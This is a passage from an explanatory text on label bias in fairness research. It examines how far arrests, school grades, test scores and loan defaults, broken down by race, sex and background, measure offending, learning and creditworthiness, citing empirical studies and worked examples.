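| Black | 12.5 | 28.9 | 34.9 | 33.0 |
| White | 60.4 | 52.2 | 48.3 | 45.9 |
| Hispanic | 18.3 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 17.6 |
| **Serious non-fatal violent crime** | | | | |
| Black | 12.5 | 35.9 | 42.8 | 36.1 |
| White | 60.4 | 43.8 | 40.9 | 38.7 |
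| Hispanic | 18.3 | 15.5 | 12.0 | 21.4 |

Police arrested Black people for violent crime at about 3.5 times the per-capita rate for white people. The equivalent ratio in victims' descriptions of offenders was about 2.7, so most of the disparity in arrests also appears in data that the police did not produce.

Dividing 3.5 by 2.7 gives a rough measure of label bias. An offence by a Black person was about 1.3 times as likely to lead to an arrest as an offence by a white person, or about 1.1 times as likely for serious crimes. The difference seems to arise before the police decide whether to make an arrest. Among incidents that victims said the police knew about, the ratio is about 1.0 for all violent crime and 0.9 for serious crime. One reason may be that victims report serious crimes more often than simple assaults, and Black people made up 51 percent of the offenders in robberies but 23 percent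 in simple assaults.

These ratios are less precise than they appear. None of the differences between Black people's share of offenders and their share of arrests was statistically significant, though white people's share of arrests (45.9 percent) was significantly lower than their share of all offenders (52.2 percent). Part of that difference may come from differing definitions of simple assault. According to Fogliato and colleagues, the Bureau counts verbal threats as simple assaults, while detailed police data include only physical attacks. The white share of offenders is also highest for simple assault.

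Victims can be wrong about an offender's race, though in two thirds of incidents they knew at least one of the offenders or had seen them before. In 14 percent of incidents, victims didn't report the offender's race at all. This was more common among Black or Hispanic victims (18 percent) than white victims (12 percent). Because most violence occurs within racial groups, the offenders whose race is missing are probably less often white than the rest, so 1.3 would be too high.

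The figures for Hispanic people are harder to interpret. They accounted for 21 percent of arrests for serious violence but 12 percent of the offenders in reported incidents. This gap could reflect heavy enforcement, but victims often cannot tell whether someone is Hispanic. They said they didn't know in 9 percent of incidents with a single offender and 12 percent of those with several.

### Arrest rates in police records

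Arrests can be a poor measure of offending in a particular place even if a group's share of arrests matches its share of offenders nationally. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) examines about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states recorded between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or white. Most Hispanic people in these data are counted as white.

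Police made an arrest in 56 percent of the incidents with a white offender and 42 percent of those with a Black offender:

| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

The lower arrest rate for Black offenders is the opposite of what one would expect if police arrested Black people more readily for the same violent crime. Geography explains much of the difference. In Memphis, 26 percent of simple assaults led to an arrest, compared with 54 percent in Nashville and its surrounding area. Within each place, the rates for Black and white offenders were similar. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults with a Black offender and only 5 percent of those with a white offender, so its low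 arrest rate lowered the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places where more of the offenders are Black. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and differences in how police forces record crimes could also contribute. If police neglect Black victims, Black offenders' records will understate their offending, so discrimination can lower a group's recorded offending as well as raise it.

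The effect on a statewide risk score could be large. Suppose 400 of every 1,000 defendants in each city go on to commit one simple assault that police hear about. At the arrest rates above, 104 of the 400 would be arrested in Memphis and 216 in Nashville. A model trained on those arrests would rate people like the Memphis defendants as about half as dangerous, and since most offenders in Memphis were Black, it would tend to understate Black defendants' risk. A tool calibrated separately for each city would avoid this, but few places have enough data to build one.

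The 2021 analysis covers only crimes that police knew about. In the 2023 study, Fogliato and colleagues also accounted for unreported crimes. They used the victim survey to estimate how likely people are to report a crime, given features such as the type of offence, the injuries and the victim's relationship to the offender. They then used these estimates to weight each crime in the police records, so that if victims report half of all crimes of a certain kind, each recorded one counts as two.

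| Offence | Police learn of it (Black / white offenders) | It leads to arrest (Black / white offenders) | Odds of arrest for white relative to Black offenders, after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offences | 21% / 19% | 5% / 5% | 1.00 |
| Robbery | 55% / 51% | 9% / 17% | 1.23 |
| Aggravated assault | 63% / 60% | 25% / 34% | 1.03 |
| Simple assault | 47% / 45% | 18% / 22% | 1.01 |

Overall, 17 percent of violent crimes by Black offenders and 21 percent of those by white offenders led to an arrest. The last column compares crimes that were alike in other recorded respects, including injuries, weapons, the state and the size of the population the police force served. Only the difference for robbery remained statistically significant. The estimates for sex offences are very imprecise because victims report so few of them.

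The adjusted odds are more relevant to whether police treat similar crimes differently according to the offender's race. For label bias, the unadjusted rates are more relevant, because a statewide model trained on arrests is affected by Memphis's low arrest rate whatever its cause. In the unadjusted rates, a violent crime by a Black person was about 0.8 times as likely to lead to an arrest as one by a white person, compared with 1.3 times in the Bureau's figures.

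Differences in the data may explain some of this disagreement. The South accounts for 60 percent of the simple assaults in the detailed police records, but only 35 percent of the reported simple assaults in the victim survey. Counting Hispanic people as white also matters, since doing the same with the Bureau's figures reduces its ratio from 1.3 to about 1.2.

In Broward County, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were rearrested for violent offenses. Neither estimate comes close to the ratio of 1.75 needed to explain that whole gap. Even a ratio of 1.3 would lower the 21 percent only to about 16 percent, leaving nearly half of the gap. This evidence is suggestive rather than decisive, since Florida isn't one of the 16 states and neither source follows defendants after their release.

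Both studies of police records also leave out incidents in which nobody recorded the offender's race. This is a particular problem for murder, because the victim can't describe the offender and police may learn the offender's race only by solving the case. Unsolved murders then drop out of the comparison. When Fogliato and colleagues counted every murder in the 16 states, the arrest rate was 58 percent, well below the rate for either group in their main sample. If unsolved cases more often involve offenders of one race, the comparison between groups will be wrong too.

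The two studies also disagree on how the victim's race matters. In 2021, white offenders generally had higher odds of arrest than Black offenders when the victim was white, but not when the victim was Black. In 2023, white offenders in assault cases had much higher odds than Black offenders only when the victim was Black. Both papers report that their statistical models don't fit the data properly, so the adjusted odds are less reliable than the simple rates.

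Other research is mixed. Surveys that ask offenders about their own crimes don't rely on victims' perceptions, and Fogliato and colleagues cite studies of jail inmates and of serious juvenile offenders that found no racial disparity in the chance of arrest. But a meta-analysis by Kochel, Wilson and Mastrofski (2011) found that police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. These findings can both be true, because police can be more likely to arrest the Black suspects they encounter and still solve a smaller share of the crimes that Black people commit.

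### Drug offences

Drug buyers have no victims who might call the police, so arrests for possession depend heavily on whom officers stop and search. Researchers also have no victims' descriptions of offenders to compare with these arrests. The best substitute is the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks people whether they have used drugs, sold drugs or driven under the influence, and whether police have arrested them.

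Zilka and colleagues used the survey's answers from 1992 to 2019 to estimate how often people who admitted to each offence were arrested. Black and Hispanic men were more likely to be arrested than white men who admitted to the same offence, so a higher rate of drug use among Black and Hispanic men can't by itself explain the difference.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, cite figures showing that Black people account for 29 percent of drug arrests but an estimated 12.5 percent of people who use illegal drugs. By those figures, a Black drug user is about 2.9 times as likely to be arrested as a drug user who is not Black. They also cite an estimate that Black and white people are equally likely to use marijuana illegally, but that police arrest Black people for possession about twice as often as white people.

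Some of this disparity could arise even if police treated the same conduct the same way. Drug arrests include arrests for selling, and "users" range from people who smoke once a year at home to people who buy on the street every day. People may also hide their drug use from interviewers, and household surveys miss people who are homeless or in prison. These problems could make 2.9 too high or too low, but they would have to be severe and differ sharply between groups to produce a ratio that large under equal enforcement.

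### From enforcement to risk scores

Unequal enforcement affects a risk score's inputs as well as its label. Zilka and colleagues estimated the effect on the inputs with a simulation and found that racial gaps in scores grew when they matched people on estimated crimes instead of arrests.

The researchers started with 10,000 people who had criminal records in Harris County, Texas. To estimate how many offences of each type each demographic group had committed, they divided its number of arrests by the chance of arrest in the national surveys. For example, 30 drug arrests would imply about 1,000 drug offences in a group with a 3 percent chance of arrest per offence, but about 3,000 in a group with a 1 percent chance. They then distributed the offences that had not led to arrest at random within each group, giving more to people who had been arrested for the same type of crime. They compared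 the scores of Black and white people of the same sex and similar age who had similar total numbers of offences, including those that had not led to arrest.

| Risk tool | Black–white gap, matched on arrests | Black–white gap, matched on estimated crimes |
|---|---|---|
| Public Safety Assessment, any new arrest | 1.1 | 7.1 |
| Public Safety Assessment, new violent arrest | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| Offender Group Reconviction Scale (UK) | 0.5 | 4.5 |
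| Virginia Pretrial Risk Assessment Instrument | 2.8 | 10.7 |

The gaps are in percentage points of each tool's range. They grow because a white person with the same number of offences has fewer arrests on average, and so gets fewer points for criminal history.

The score for violent arrests was less affected than the score for any arrest, and Zilka and colleagues think drug offences and drunk driving are the likely reason. But the gap in the violent-arrest score still grew fivefold, which is surprising if arrests measure violence fairly evenly. This may be because the researchers matched people on all their offences, so unseen drug crimes affected who was compared with whom even for the violence score.

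The results depend on assumptions that nobody can check. The main version of the simulation assigns all the unseen crimes to people who already have a record, though people who have never been arrested must have committed some of them. Estimating the share committed by people without a record made the gaps slightly smaller. The simulation also applies national arrest rates to a single county. Raising the assumed arrest rates for Black people fivefold only about doubled the gaps, so the exact rates may matter less than expected. For Hispanic people, the simulation showed no consistent effect, perhaps because the victim survey had too little data to estimate their arrest rates separately.

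### Is the accuracy cost of fairness overstated?

Researchers often use rearrest while doubting that it is a good measure of offending. Coston used rearrest within two years to demonstrate a validity test, but warned against building models on it. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use the weakness of arrest data to challenge an objection to fairness constraints such as demographic parity. The objection is that these constraints make predictions less accurate, so courts release more people who go on to commit crimes.

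Supporters of fairness constraints reply that their critics measure accuracy by how well a model predicts arrests. If arrest records exaggerate Black defendants' offending relative to white defendants', a constraint that makes a model worse at predicting arrests might make it no worse, or even better, at predicting crime.

This reasoning is correct, but its conclusion depends on the size of the bias. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a constraint could overcorrect, and claim that it avoids reducing safety only if it removes no more than the bias in the arrest data. Demographic parity removes the whole gap between groups. For violent rearrests in Broward County, even the higher estimate of label bias would justify removing only about half of that gap. If the lower estimate is right, arrests understate Black defendants' violent offending relative to white defendants', and the adjustment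 should go in the other direction.

The article says little about evidence of this kind and states that "reliable quantitative data on who commits crimes does not exist". That is too pessimistic about violence, because victims' descriptions, though imperfect, are good enough to rule out some explanations. The article also cites research that found no higher rate of violent crime among Black people after controlling for socioeconomic conditions and neighbourhood crime rates. Such controls can help explain *why* groups offend at different rates, but they don't show that the rates are equal.

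The article suggests its own estimate of the bias in arrest data, based on its finding that Black defendants' COMPAS scores were 12 to 19 percent higher than those of otherwise similar people. But a gap in scores doesn't measure the difference in the chance of arrest for the same crime. The article also lists no count of past arrests or convictions among its variables, so the people it treats as similar may have had very different records.

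Its experiment with demographic parity illustrates the difficulty. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai tested a model with and without the constraint on 1,244 people, of whom 441 had a new arrest. (The article uses "false positive" in two opposite senses. The counts here follow its conclusion, which implies a rearrest rate of 35 percent, close to the corrected rate for the COMPAS data.)

| | Black defendants, no constraint | Black defendants, parity | Other defendants, no constraint | Other defendants, parity |
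|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 155 | 12 | 55 | 8 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 63 | 2 | 27 | 1 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 107 | 250 | 124 | 171 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 296 | 357 | 417 | 443 |

The constrained model achieved near-equality by flagging only about 2 percent of each group. It missed 421 of the 441 people with a new arrest, compared with 231 without the constraint. Bias against Black defendants in the arrest data might account for some of the extra misses among Black defendants, but it can't account for the 47 extra misses in the other group.

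A second experiment, with equalised odds as the constraint, supports the article's thesis better. Overall accuracy at predicting rearrest fell only from 76.5 to 75.9 percent. Wrongly flagged people fell from 141 to 39, while missed rearrests rose from 151 to 261. The loss of accuracy can therefore be small even if arrests are assumed to measure offending correctly. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to release someone who reoffends than to detain someone who wouldn't have.

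The argument from biased arrests is most convincing for drug possession, where the disparity in enforcement is large and in the direction that Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's argument requires. Survey evidence also supports the argument for drunk driving, at least among men. The argument is weak for assault, and for robbery the evidence from police records points the other way. Victims report too few sex offences for anyone to be confident about those. The argument is also hard to assess for most burglary and theft, because the victim often never sees the offender.

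A score for new arrests of any kind mixes all of these offences, and a modest number of drug arrests can have a large effect. Suppose that two groups of the same size offend equally and that police treat them equally, except that one group is 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for drugs. If the other group has 100 new arrests, 16 of them for drugs, the first will have 84 arrests for other offences and about 46 for drugs, or 130 in all. The ratio of 130 to 100 is about the same as the ratio of Black to white defendants' general rearrest rates in Broward County. The true effect there is probably smaller, since the 2.9 comes from the general population, not from people police already know. Still, drug enforcement alone could plausibly account for a good part of the gap in general rearrests, but not the gap in violent rearrests.

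Cofone and Khern-am-nuai suggest that developers avoid using drug arrests to predict recidivism. This fits the evidence better than imposing parity on every kind of arrest. Developers would have to remove drug arrests from the inputs as well as the label, because otherwise old drug arrests would still raise people's scores for other crimes.

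## Grades and test scores as measures of learning

Schools and colleges keep both teachers' grades and standardised test scores for the same students, so researchers can compare the two. When a group's grades and test scores don't match, either measure could be wrong, but the two can also differ without either being wrong.

A model can use grades as an input, a target, or both. A college can use applicants' school grades to predict how they will do. An early-warning system, which looks for students who are about to fail, may predict a grade. Many models use grades as both, predicting a student's final average from the marks so far.

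A grade also reflects things other than learning. Grading is stricter in some subjects than in others, some teachers are more generous, and some give credit for attendance or good behaviour. Suppose that equally good students average 2.8 in engineering and 3.3 in the humanities, on the four-point scale that US colleges use. If 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another choose engineering, and the rest choose the humanities, the first group's average will be 0.15 points lower, even though both groups have learned equally well.

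### Cleary's rule

In 1968, T. A. Cleary proposed the most influential definition of a biased test. *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) explains that Cleary's rule counts a test as unbiased if the same equation predicts later performance from test scores in every group. Suppose that students who score 1,100 on an admission test later earn average grades of 3.0 in one group and 2.8 in another. The test fails the rule, and a common equation that predicts 2.9 for all of them overpredicts the second group's grades.

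In the United States, researchers have repeatedly found over-prediction for Black and Hispanic students. *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT* (Marini, Westrick and colleagues, 2019) examined 223,858 first-year students at 171 colleges for the College Board, which owns the SAT admission test. The last three columns give each group's actual average minus its predicted average, so a negative number means over-prediction.

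| Group | Average first-year grade | Predicted from SAT | Predicted from school grades | Predicted from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 2.68 | −0.13 | −0.18 | −0.10 |
| Hispanic | 2.84 | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| White | 3.12 | +0.04 | +0.05 | +0.03 |
| Asian | 3.17 | +0.02 | +0.08 | +0.03 |
| Men | 2.91 | −0.16 | −0.08 | −0.11 |
| Women | 3.11 | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| Parents without a high school diploma | 2.74 | −0.04 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
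| Parent with a graduate degree | 3.20 | +0.03 | +0.09 | +0.04 |

With both predictors, the common equation predicted an average of 2.78 for Black students and 3.09 for white students, a gap of 0.31 points, but the actual gap was 0.44. Marini and colleagues call the errors minor because the predictions were off by more than a fifth of a standard deviation for only one small group, 319 Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students.

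By Cleary's rule, the SAT is slightly biased in favour of Black students and against women. Critics who think the test understates what Black students know would expect it to be biased against them. A test that treats everyone alike can also over-predict a group's grades, so some researchers have been too quick to cite over-prediction as evidence that tests like the SAT are biased against the majority.

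### Kelley's formula

Every test score contains some luck. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences in ability, and not from chance. In 1927 Truman Kelley published a formula for estimating someone's true ability from an imperfect score:

estimate = reliability × score + (1 − reliability) × group average

Suppose a test's reliability is 0.8 and two students both score 110. If the first comes from a group that averages 100, the estimated true score is 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 100, or 108. If the second comes from a group that averages 90, it is 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 90, or 106. A score of 110 is further above the average in the second group, so more of the students in that group who got it scored above their true level.

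If college grades depend on true ability, a student from the lower-scoring group will on average earn lower grades than a student with the same test score from the higher-scoring group. An equation that predicts grades from the score alone will therefore over-predict for the lower-scoring group, even though the test is equally noisy for both groups and favours neither.

Khani and Liang (2020), in *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, showed that the same thing happens in machine learning under very favourable conditions. They assumed unlimited data, correct labels and the same true relationship between ability and outcome in both groups, and then added equal random noise to everyone's inputs. For a linear model with one input that tracks ability one for one, the difference between the groups' average errors is:

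share of variation that is noise × difference between the groups' true averages

Suppose the two groups above are the same size and each has a standard deviation of 15. Noise is 20 percent of the variation within each group but 18 percent of the variation overall, because the difference between the groups adds to the real variation. The average errors therefore differ by 0.18 × 10, or 1.8 points. On average, the model over-predicts by 0.9 points for the lower group and under-predicts by 0.9 points for the higher one. A more reliable test would reduce these errors, but collecting more students' scores wouldn't.

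Khani and Liang also added noise to real data, including records of 649 secondary-school students and 20,798 law students. When the model wasn't given students' groups, more noise widened the gap in average errors between groups that had different averages. Men and women in the law-school data had similar averages, and more noise didn't widen the gap in their average errors.

A model that knows each student's group can apply Kelley's formula and remove the average error in both groups. But it then gives equally able students different predictions. In the example, students with a true ability of 100 would on average get a prediction of 100 if they came from the higher group and 98 if they came from the lower one. This difference could also persist after the groups became equal, because a model trained partly on earlier students would keep predicting lower ability for the formerly lower group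 until newer data outweighed the old.

Whether a prediction should take account of a person's group may depend on what the prediction is for. Borsboom and colleagues quote the statistician Howard Wainer, who distinguishes between tests as measurements and tests as contests. A doctor making a diagnosis should use whatever makes it more accurate, including facts about the patient's group. In a contest for a college place, Wainer thinks it would be wrong to prefer one of two applicants with the same score because that applicant's mother had more education. Borsboom and colleagues tend to agree, but they warn that the errors from ignoring group can do harm too. If a college accepts more students from one group who then struggle, people may take that as support for their prejudices.

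### Equal measurement against equal prediction

A test is measurement invariant if people who are equal on the construct have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. The test in the example is measurement invariant but fails Cleary's rule. Borsboom and colleagues cite a proof by the psychometrician Roger Millsap that, under the standard statistical model, a test almost never satisfies both conditions when groups differ on the construct.

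The examiners could make the test in the example pass Cleary's rule by taking 2.5 points off the score of everyone in the lower group. A recorded score of 110 would then imply a true ability of about 108 in both groups. But students from the lower group with a true ability of 100 would now average 97.5 on the test, while equally able students from the higher group would average 100. Few people would call that a fairer test, yet adding questions that are unfair to the lower group can have the same effect.

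The conclusion can also depend on whether one compares the grades of students with the same test score or the test scores of students with the same grade. Suppose that college grades, put on the same scale, are as noisy as the test. Among students who earned a grade of 110, those from the higher group would have averaged 108 on the test and those from the lower group 106. Someone could cite these figures as evidence that the test underrates the lower group, while someone making the other comparison could use the same students' records to argue that it overrates them.

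Borsboom and colleagues conclude that measurement invariance is the better definition of an unbiased test because it concerns what the test measures, not a later outcome that researchers choose. But measurement invariance doesn't guarantee equal error rates. In their simulations, two groups differed by one standard deviation in ability, and a selector took the top 5 or 25 percent of test-takers. Suitable candidates from the lower-ability group were 5 to 10 percentage points less likely to be selected. With less reliable tests, the share of accepted candidates who were suitable differed between the groups by up to 20 percentage points.

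To see how the first of these gaps arises, suppose a suitable candidate just above the required ability has a 16 percent chance of failing the test through bad luck, and one well above it has a 2 percent chance. If 80 percent of one group's suitable candidates are just above the required ability and the rest are well above it, the test wrongly rejects about 13 percent of them. In a group where only 20 percent are just above it, the test wrongly rejects about 5 percent. The problem resembles infra-marginality, since both come from differences in how groups are spread around a cut-off.

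Heesen and Romeijn corrected some mistakes in the original proofs and showed that the conflict doesn't depend on abilities following a bell curve (*Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*, 2022). They also suggest that Chouldechova, as well as Kleinberg and colleagues, rediscovered much the same problem with their COMPAS theorems, probably without knowing the earlier work on tests.

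### How much of the over-prediction is noise?

Kelley's formula shows that noise can produce over-prediction, but noise can't explain the whole table. Women in the study by Marini and colleagues averaged about 50 points less than men on the SAT. Noise should therefore have made the SAT over-predict their college grades, but the SAT under-predicted them. Women may choose courses with more generous marking, or work harder than men with the same scores.

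*High-Stakes Testing Case Study* (Culpepper, Aguinis and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence on noise in SAT scores for Black and Hispanic students. It uses records from 176 colleges for students who enrolled between 2006 and 2008, and compares predictions from their actual scores with predictions from an estimate of the ability underlying all three parts of the SAT, which removes much of the noise. Before this correction, Black students' first-year grades were on average 0.19 points lower than those of white students with the same scores and school grades. The correction reduced the difference to 0.17 points for Black students, and from 0.10 to 0.09 for Hispanic students.

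Noise in the SAT therefore seems to explain only about a tenth of the average over-prediction. Culpepper and colleagues emphasise that about a quarter of the statistically significant differences stopped being significant, but an estimate can lose significance without shrinking much. Their method didn't correct for noise in school grades, so noise as a whole may explain somewhat more.

The same study tested for measurement invariance. On the maths part, Black students scored 0.35 standard deviations lower than white students with the same estimated ability, and Hispanic students scored 0.19 standard deviations lower. There was almost no difference on the writing part. At first sight, this looks like strong evidence that the maths test is biased.

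But Culpepper and colleagues had to assume that at least one part of the SAT is fair, and they chose the reading part. So their result is that the racial gap in maths scores is larger than one would expect from the gap in reading scores. The maths questions could be unfair, or some students could have had worse maths teaching, and they acknowledge that they can't tell which. If the questions were unfair, one would expect Black students to do better in college than their scores predict, but they do worse. This suggests a real gap in preparation, unless college grades understate their learning too.

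A student's high school may matter more than race in the over-prediction of college grades. *Differential Prediction for Disadvantaged Students and Schools* (Mbekeani, 2018) examined students at the City University of New York. Once the model included school characteristics, it did not over-predict by race among students from the same high school. The model over-predicted college grades for students of all races from schools with larger shares of Black and Hispanic pupils.

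Those schools may prepare their students less well for college in ways that scores don't capture. Kelley's formula might also help explain the over-prediction, since it applies to schools as much as to races, and a high score from a low-scoring school is more likely to include some luck. Either way, "the test over-predicts for Black students" would be a misleading summary of the New York results.

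### When the grades are wrong

Cleary's rule uses college grades to judge the test, so biased marking can make a fair test look biased. Suppose two groups learn equally and the admission test is fair, but teachers at school and at college give one group 0.2 points less for the same work. Students from that group will then earn college grades 0.2 points lower than other students with the same test score, and the test will appear to favour them. If school grades have a reliability of 0.8, the difference among students with the same school grades will be only 0.04 points. School grades will therefore look fairer than the test, because they share the bias in college grades.

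Researchers can look for unfair marking by comparing teachers' marks with those of examiners who don't know whose work they are reading. Victor Lavy did this in 2008 with Israeli school-leaving exams, which give each student one mark from their own school and one from an outside examiner who sees no names. Boys got lower marks from their own teachers than girls with the same blind marks. In a 2013 study in England, Simon Burgess and Ellen Greaves compared teachers' assessments with externally marked tests and found that teachers rated some ethnic minorities lower, and others higher, than white pupils with the same test results.

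A teacher's mark can differ from an exam mark without being biased. Teachers see months of work, including projects and discussions, while an examiner sees one paper. If girls do more of the coursework, a teacher's higher mark for them may accurately reflect work that the exam leaves out. Whether the higher mark is an error depends on whether the grade is supposed to measure only knowledge of the subject or effort as well.

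The figures for sex from Marini and colleagues fit this account. Women did better in college than men with the same SAT scores, by 0.28 points, but the difference was half as large among men and women with the same school grades. This would be expected if school and college grades both reflect something that benefits women, which could be generous marking or diligence. For Black students, though, school grades over-predicted college results by more than the SAT did. A marking penalty of the same size at school and at college would not produce that. Differences between high schools in marking standards or teaching seem a more likely explanation.

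### Recent evidence on admission tests

Many American colleges stopped requiring admission tests around 2020, and some have since brought them back. The most prominent recent study is *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges* (Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues, 2025), which used records from several of the Ivy-Plus colleges (the eight Ivy League universities plus Chicago, Duke, MIT and Stanford). It found that among students of the same race, sex and socioeconomic status, test scores predicted first-year college grades about four times as strongly as high school grades did.

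Friedman and colleagues report that students with a perfect SAT or ACT score earned first-year college grades 0.43 points higher than students with a 1200 on the SAT or a 25 on the ACT. According to a summary from the study's funder, the Overdeck Family Foundation, first-year grades differed by less than 0.1 points between students with high school averages of 4.0 and 3.2. Students from different backgrounds with the same test score did about equally well, so the tests roughly satisfied Cleary's rule at these colleges.

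The result doesn't seem to hold everywhere. *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at a Public University System* (Joyce, Khosroshahi and colleagues) examined students who entered a large urban public university system between 2010 and 2019, and its findings were contrary to those from the elite private colleges. In The Brown Daily Herald's *SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools* (2024), Elaine Allensworth of the University of Chicago cited a 2020 study she co-wrote, in which school grades predicted college graduation better than ACT scores did. Her study followed high-school students in general, before colleges had selected any of them.

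The two sets of results can be reconciled, because school grades can't do much to distinguish between students at a college where nearly everyone had almost perfect grades. Marini and colleagues saw the same pattern in 2019, when they found that the SAT was the better predictor at more selective colleges and school grades were better at less selective ones. The College Board notes in *Relationship Between SAT Scores and Postsecondary STEM Success* that so many students now have very strong school grades that it can be hard to tell who is ready for first-year science and maths.

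These studies mostly compare how well each record predicts college grades. A test that predicts them better is more useful for choosing students who will get good grades, but it isn't necessarily a better measure of learning. Whatever helps people do well on tests, including expensive preparation, could also raise their college grades.

### Models that predict who will struggle

Early-warning models usually aim to help the students they flag, so the direction of bias in marking affects who is harmed. If teachers mark boys too harshly, an admissions model will turn away some boys who deserved a place, while an early-warning model will offer some boys tutoring they don't need. If teachers mark a group too generously, its struggling students will appear to be doing well and miss out on help.

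In *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, Dunkelau and Duong (2022) argue that models that predict academic performance should satisfy equalised odds. They reason that every student benefits from a correct prediction, because those who need help get it and those who don't are left alone. If more students in a disadvantaged group are at risk, more of them will get help, but demographic parity might prevent this.

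Dunkelau and Duong's argument relies on the assumption that "what you see is what you get". They say that nobody can assume grading is unbiased, but they argue that once teachers have awarded the early grades, the final average follows from them. If a master's programme admits everyone above a certain average, a model that predicts the average correctly is right about who will qualify, even if some of the marks were unfair.

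This defence is sound for a model meant to predict eligibility, but not for one meant to find students who haven't understood the material, because the final average is then only a proxy label for understanding. Dunkelau and Duong accept that bias in grading might remain even if their recommendation were followed.

A model can avoid some of these problems by predicting an outcome that depends less on one teacher's judgement. Wisconsin's public schools use a system that predicts which pupils will drop out. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023), in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools*, evaluated it with nearly a decade of data and found that it ranked pupils accurately by risk. But they couldn't rule out that it had no effect on graduation rates. They also argue that the state could direct help about as efficiently using only pupils' schools and districts,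 without scoring individuals. Like the New York results, this suggests that much of the useful information is about where pupils went to school.

### Checking human predictions against exam results

Researchers rarely have both a biased label and a better one for the same people. Lenders and Calders (2022), in *A New Benchmarking Dataset for Fair ML*, created such a dataset from existing records of students' study habits, free time and exam results. They gave participants limited information about each student and asked them to predict the student's grade. The participants' predictions were biased against boys, as the researchers expected from a pilot study.

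A developer can train a model on the participants' predictions and then check it against the students' actual results. Earlier researchers had mostly used simulated data, with bias they had invented, to test methods for correcting label bias. Here the bias comes from real people, although according to *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) the experiment primed them to be biased.

*ProbLog4Fairness* used the data from 856 students to compare a new correction method with several existing ones. The existing methods wrongly appeared to do better when the researchers scored the models against the biased predictions, but the new method did better when they used the actual exam results. The new method had an advantage, though, because the researchers supplied it with how often the labels were biased, which a school would rarely know. *ABCFair* (2024), a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, also uses both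 sets of labels, and looks at differences by parents' education as well as by sex.

Lenders and Calders treat the exam results as fair because every student sat the exam and had a chance to show what they could do. That avoids selective labels but doesn't remove any bias in the marking. If the teachers who marked these exams were also harsher on boys, as Lavy found in Israel, the "fair" labels would contain some of the same bias, and the comparison would understate the error in the participants' predictions.

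## Loan default as a measure of creditworthiness

A default seems to depend only on the borrower, because a payment either arrives by its due date or doesn't. An arrest, by contrast, depends on the police, and a grade depends on a teacher. According to Albanesi and Vamossy (2024), in *Credit Scores*, US credit scores are built to predict whether a person will fall at least 90 days behind on any debt in the next two years. In their national sample of credit files, 18.4 percent of people did so.

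The construct is creditworthiness, or how likely someone is to repay a loan on reasonable terms. Default is not a fully direct measure of it, because what lenders do also affects who defaults and whose default is recorded.

### How lenders affect default

Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues (2025), in *Credit Access in the United States*, compare monthly payments on a five-year, $20,000 car loan at average interest rates. A borrower with a good ("prime") score pays 6.87 percent, or about $395 a month, while one with a slightly lower ("near prime") score pays 9.83 percent, or about $423. Someone who could just manage $395 might miss payments of $423, so a score that wrongly rates a borrower as risky can help cause the default it predicts. The default would be recorded accurately, but it would partly reflect the higher interest rate.

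Forbearance and collection practices affect whether a credit file shows a default. A lender that grants forbearance lets a borrower pause payments, and the file may then show no default. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, cite evidence that forbearance is more common among low-income borrowers and in areas with more minority residents, so the records may understate default in those groups. Payday lenders often don't report defaults to the main credit bureaus, while an unpaid phone bill typically appears in a credit file once the company has sent it to a debt collector. If companies sent bills to collectors sooner in some neighbourhoods than in others, the same missed payment would leave different records.

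### Scores and late payments by race and parental income

Bakker and colleagues have unusually good data on how scores relate to later repayment. They linked a credit bureau's files to census and tax records for more than 25 million Americans. This gave them people's own reports of their race and, for people born between 1978 and 1985, their parents' income. The score they studied, VantageScore 4.0, runs from 300 to 850. A revised version of the study, *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026), looks more closely at what causes the gaps. "Seriously late" in this table means at least 90 days late:

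| Group | Average score in 2020 | Seriously late on a payment in the four years before age 30 | Seriously late in the next four years, among people who scored 650 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 621 | 73% | 61% |
| Hispanic | 670 | 50% | 52% |
| White | 719 | 36% | 47% |
| Asian | 746 | 20% | 39% |
| Parents in the poorest fifth | 630 | 62% | 54% |
| Parents in the richest fifth | 740 | 20% | 43% |

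Parental income doesn't account for the racial gap. Black people whose parents were at the 90th percentile of income had about the same average score as white people whose parents were at the 25th. The gap is also about as large at age 60 (92 points) as at age 25 (95 points).

Unequal access to a first account doesn't seem to be the cause either. At age 30, Black people were at least as likely as others to have a credit file, and they averaged 10 accounts, compared with 11 for white people. Among young adults, late payments and similar problems statistically explained 65 percent of the Black–white gap in scores, while the type and age of people's first account explained 1 percent. "Authorised user" cards, which let children benefit from a parent's good credit, explained another 12 percent.

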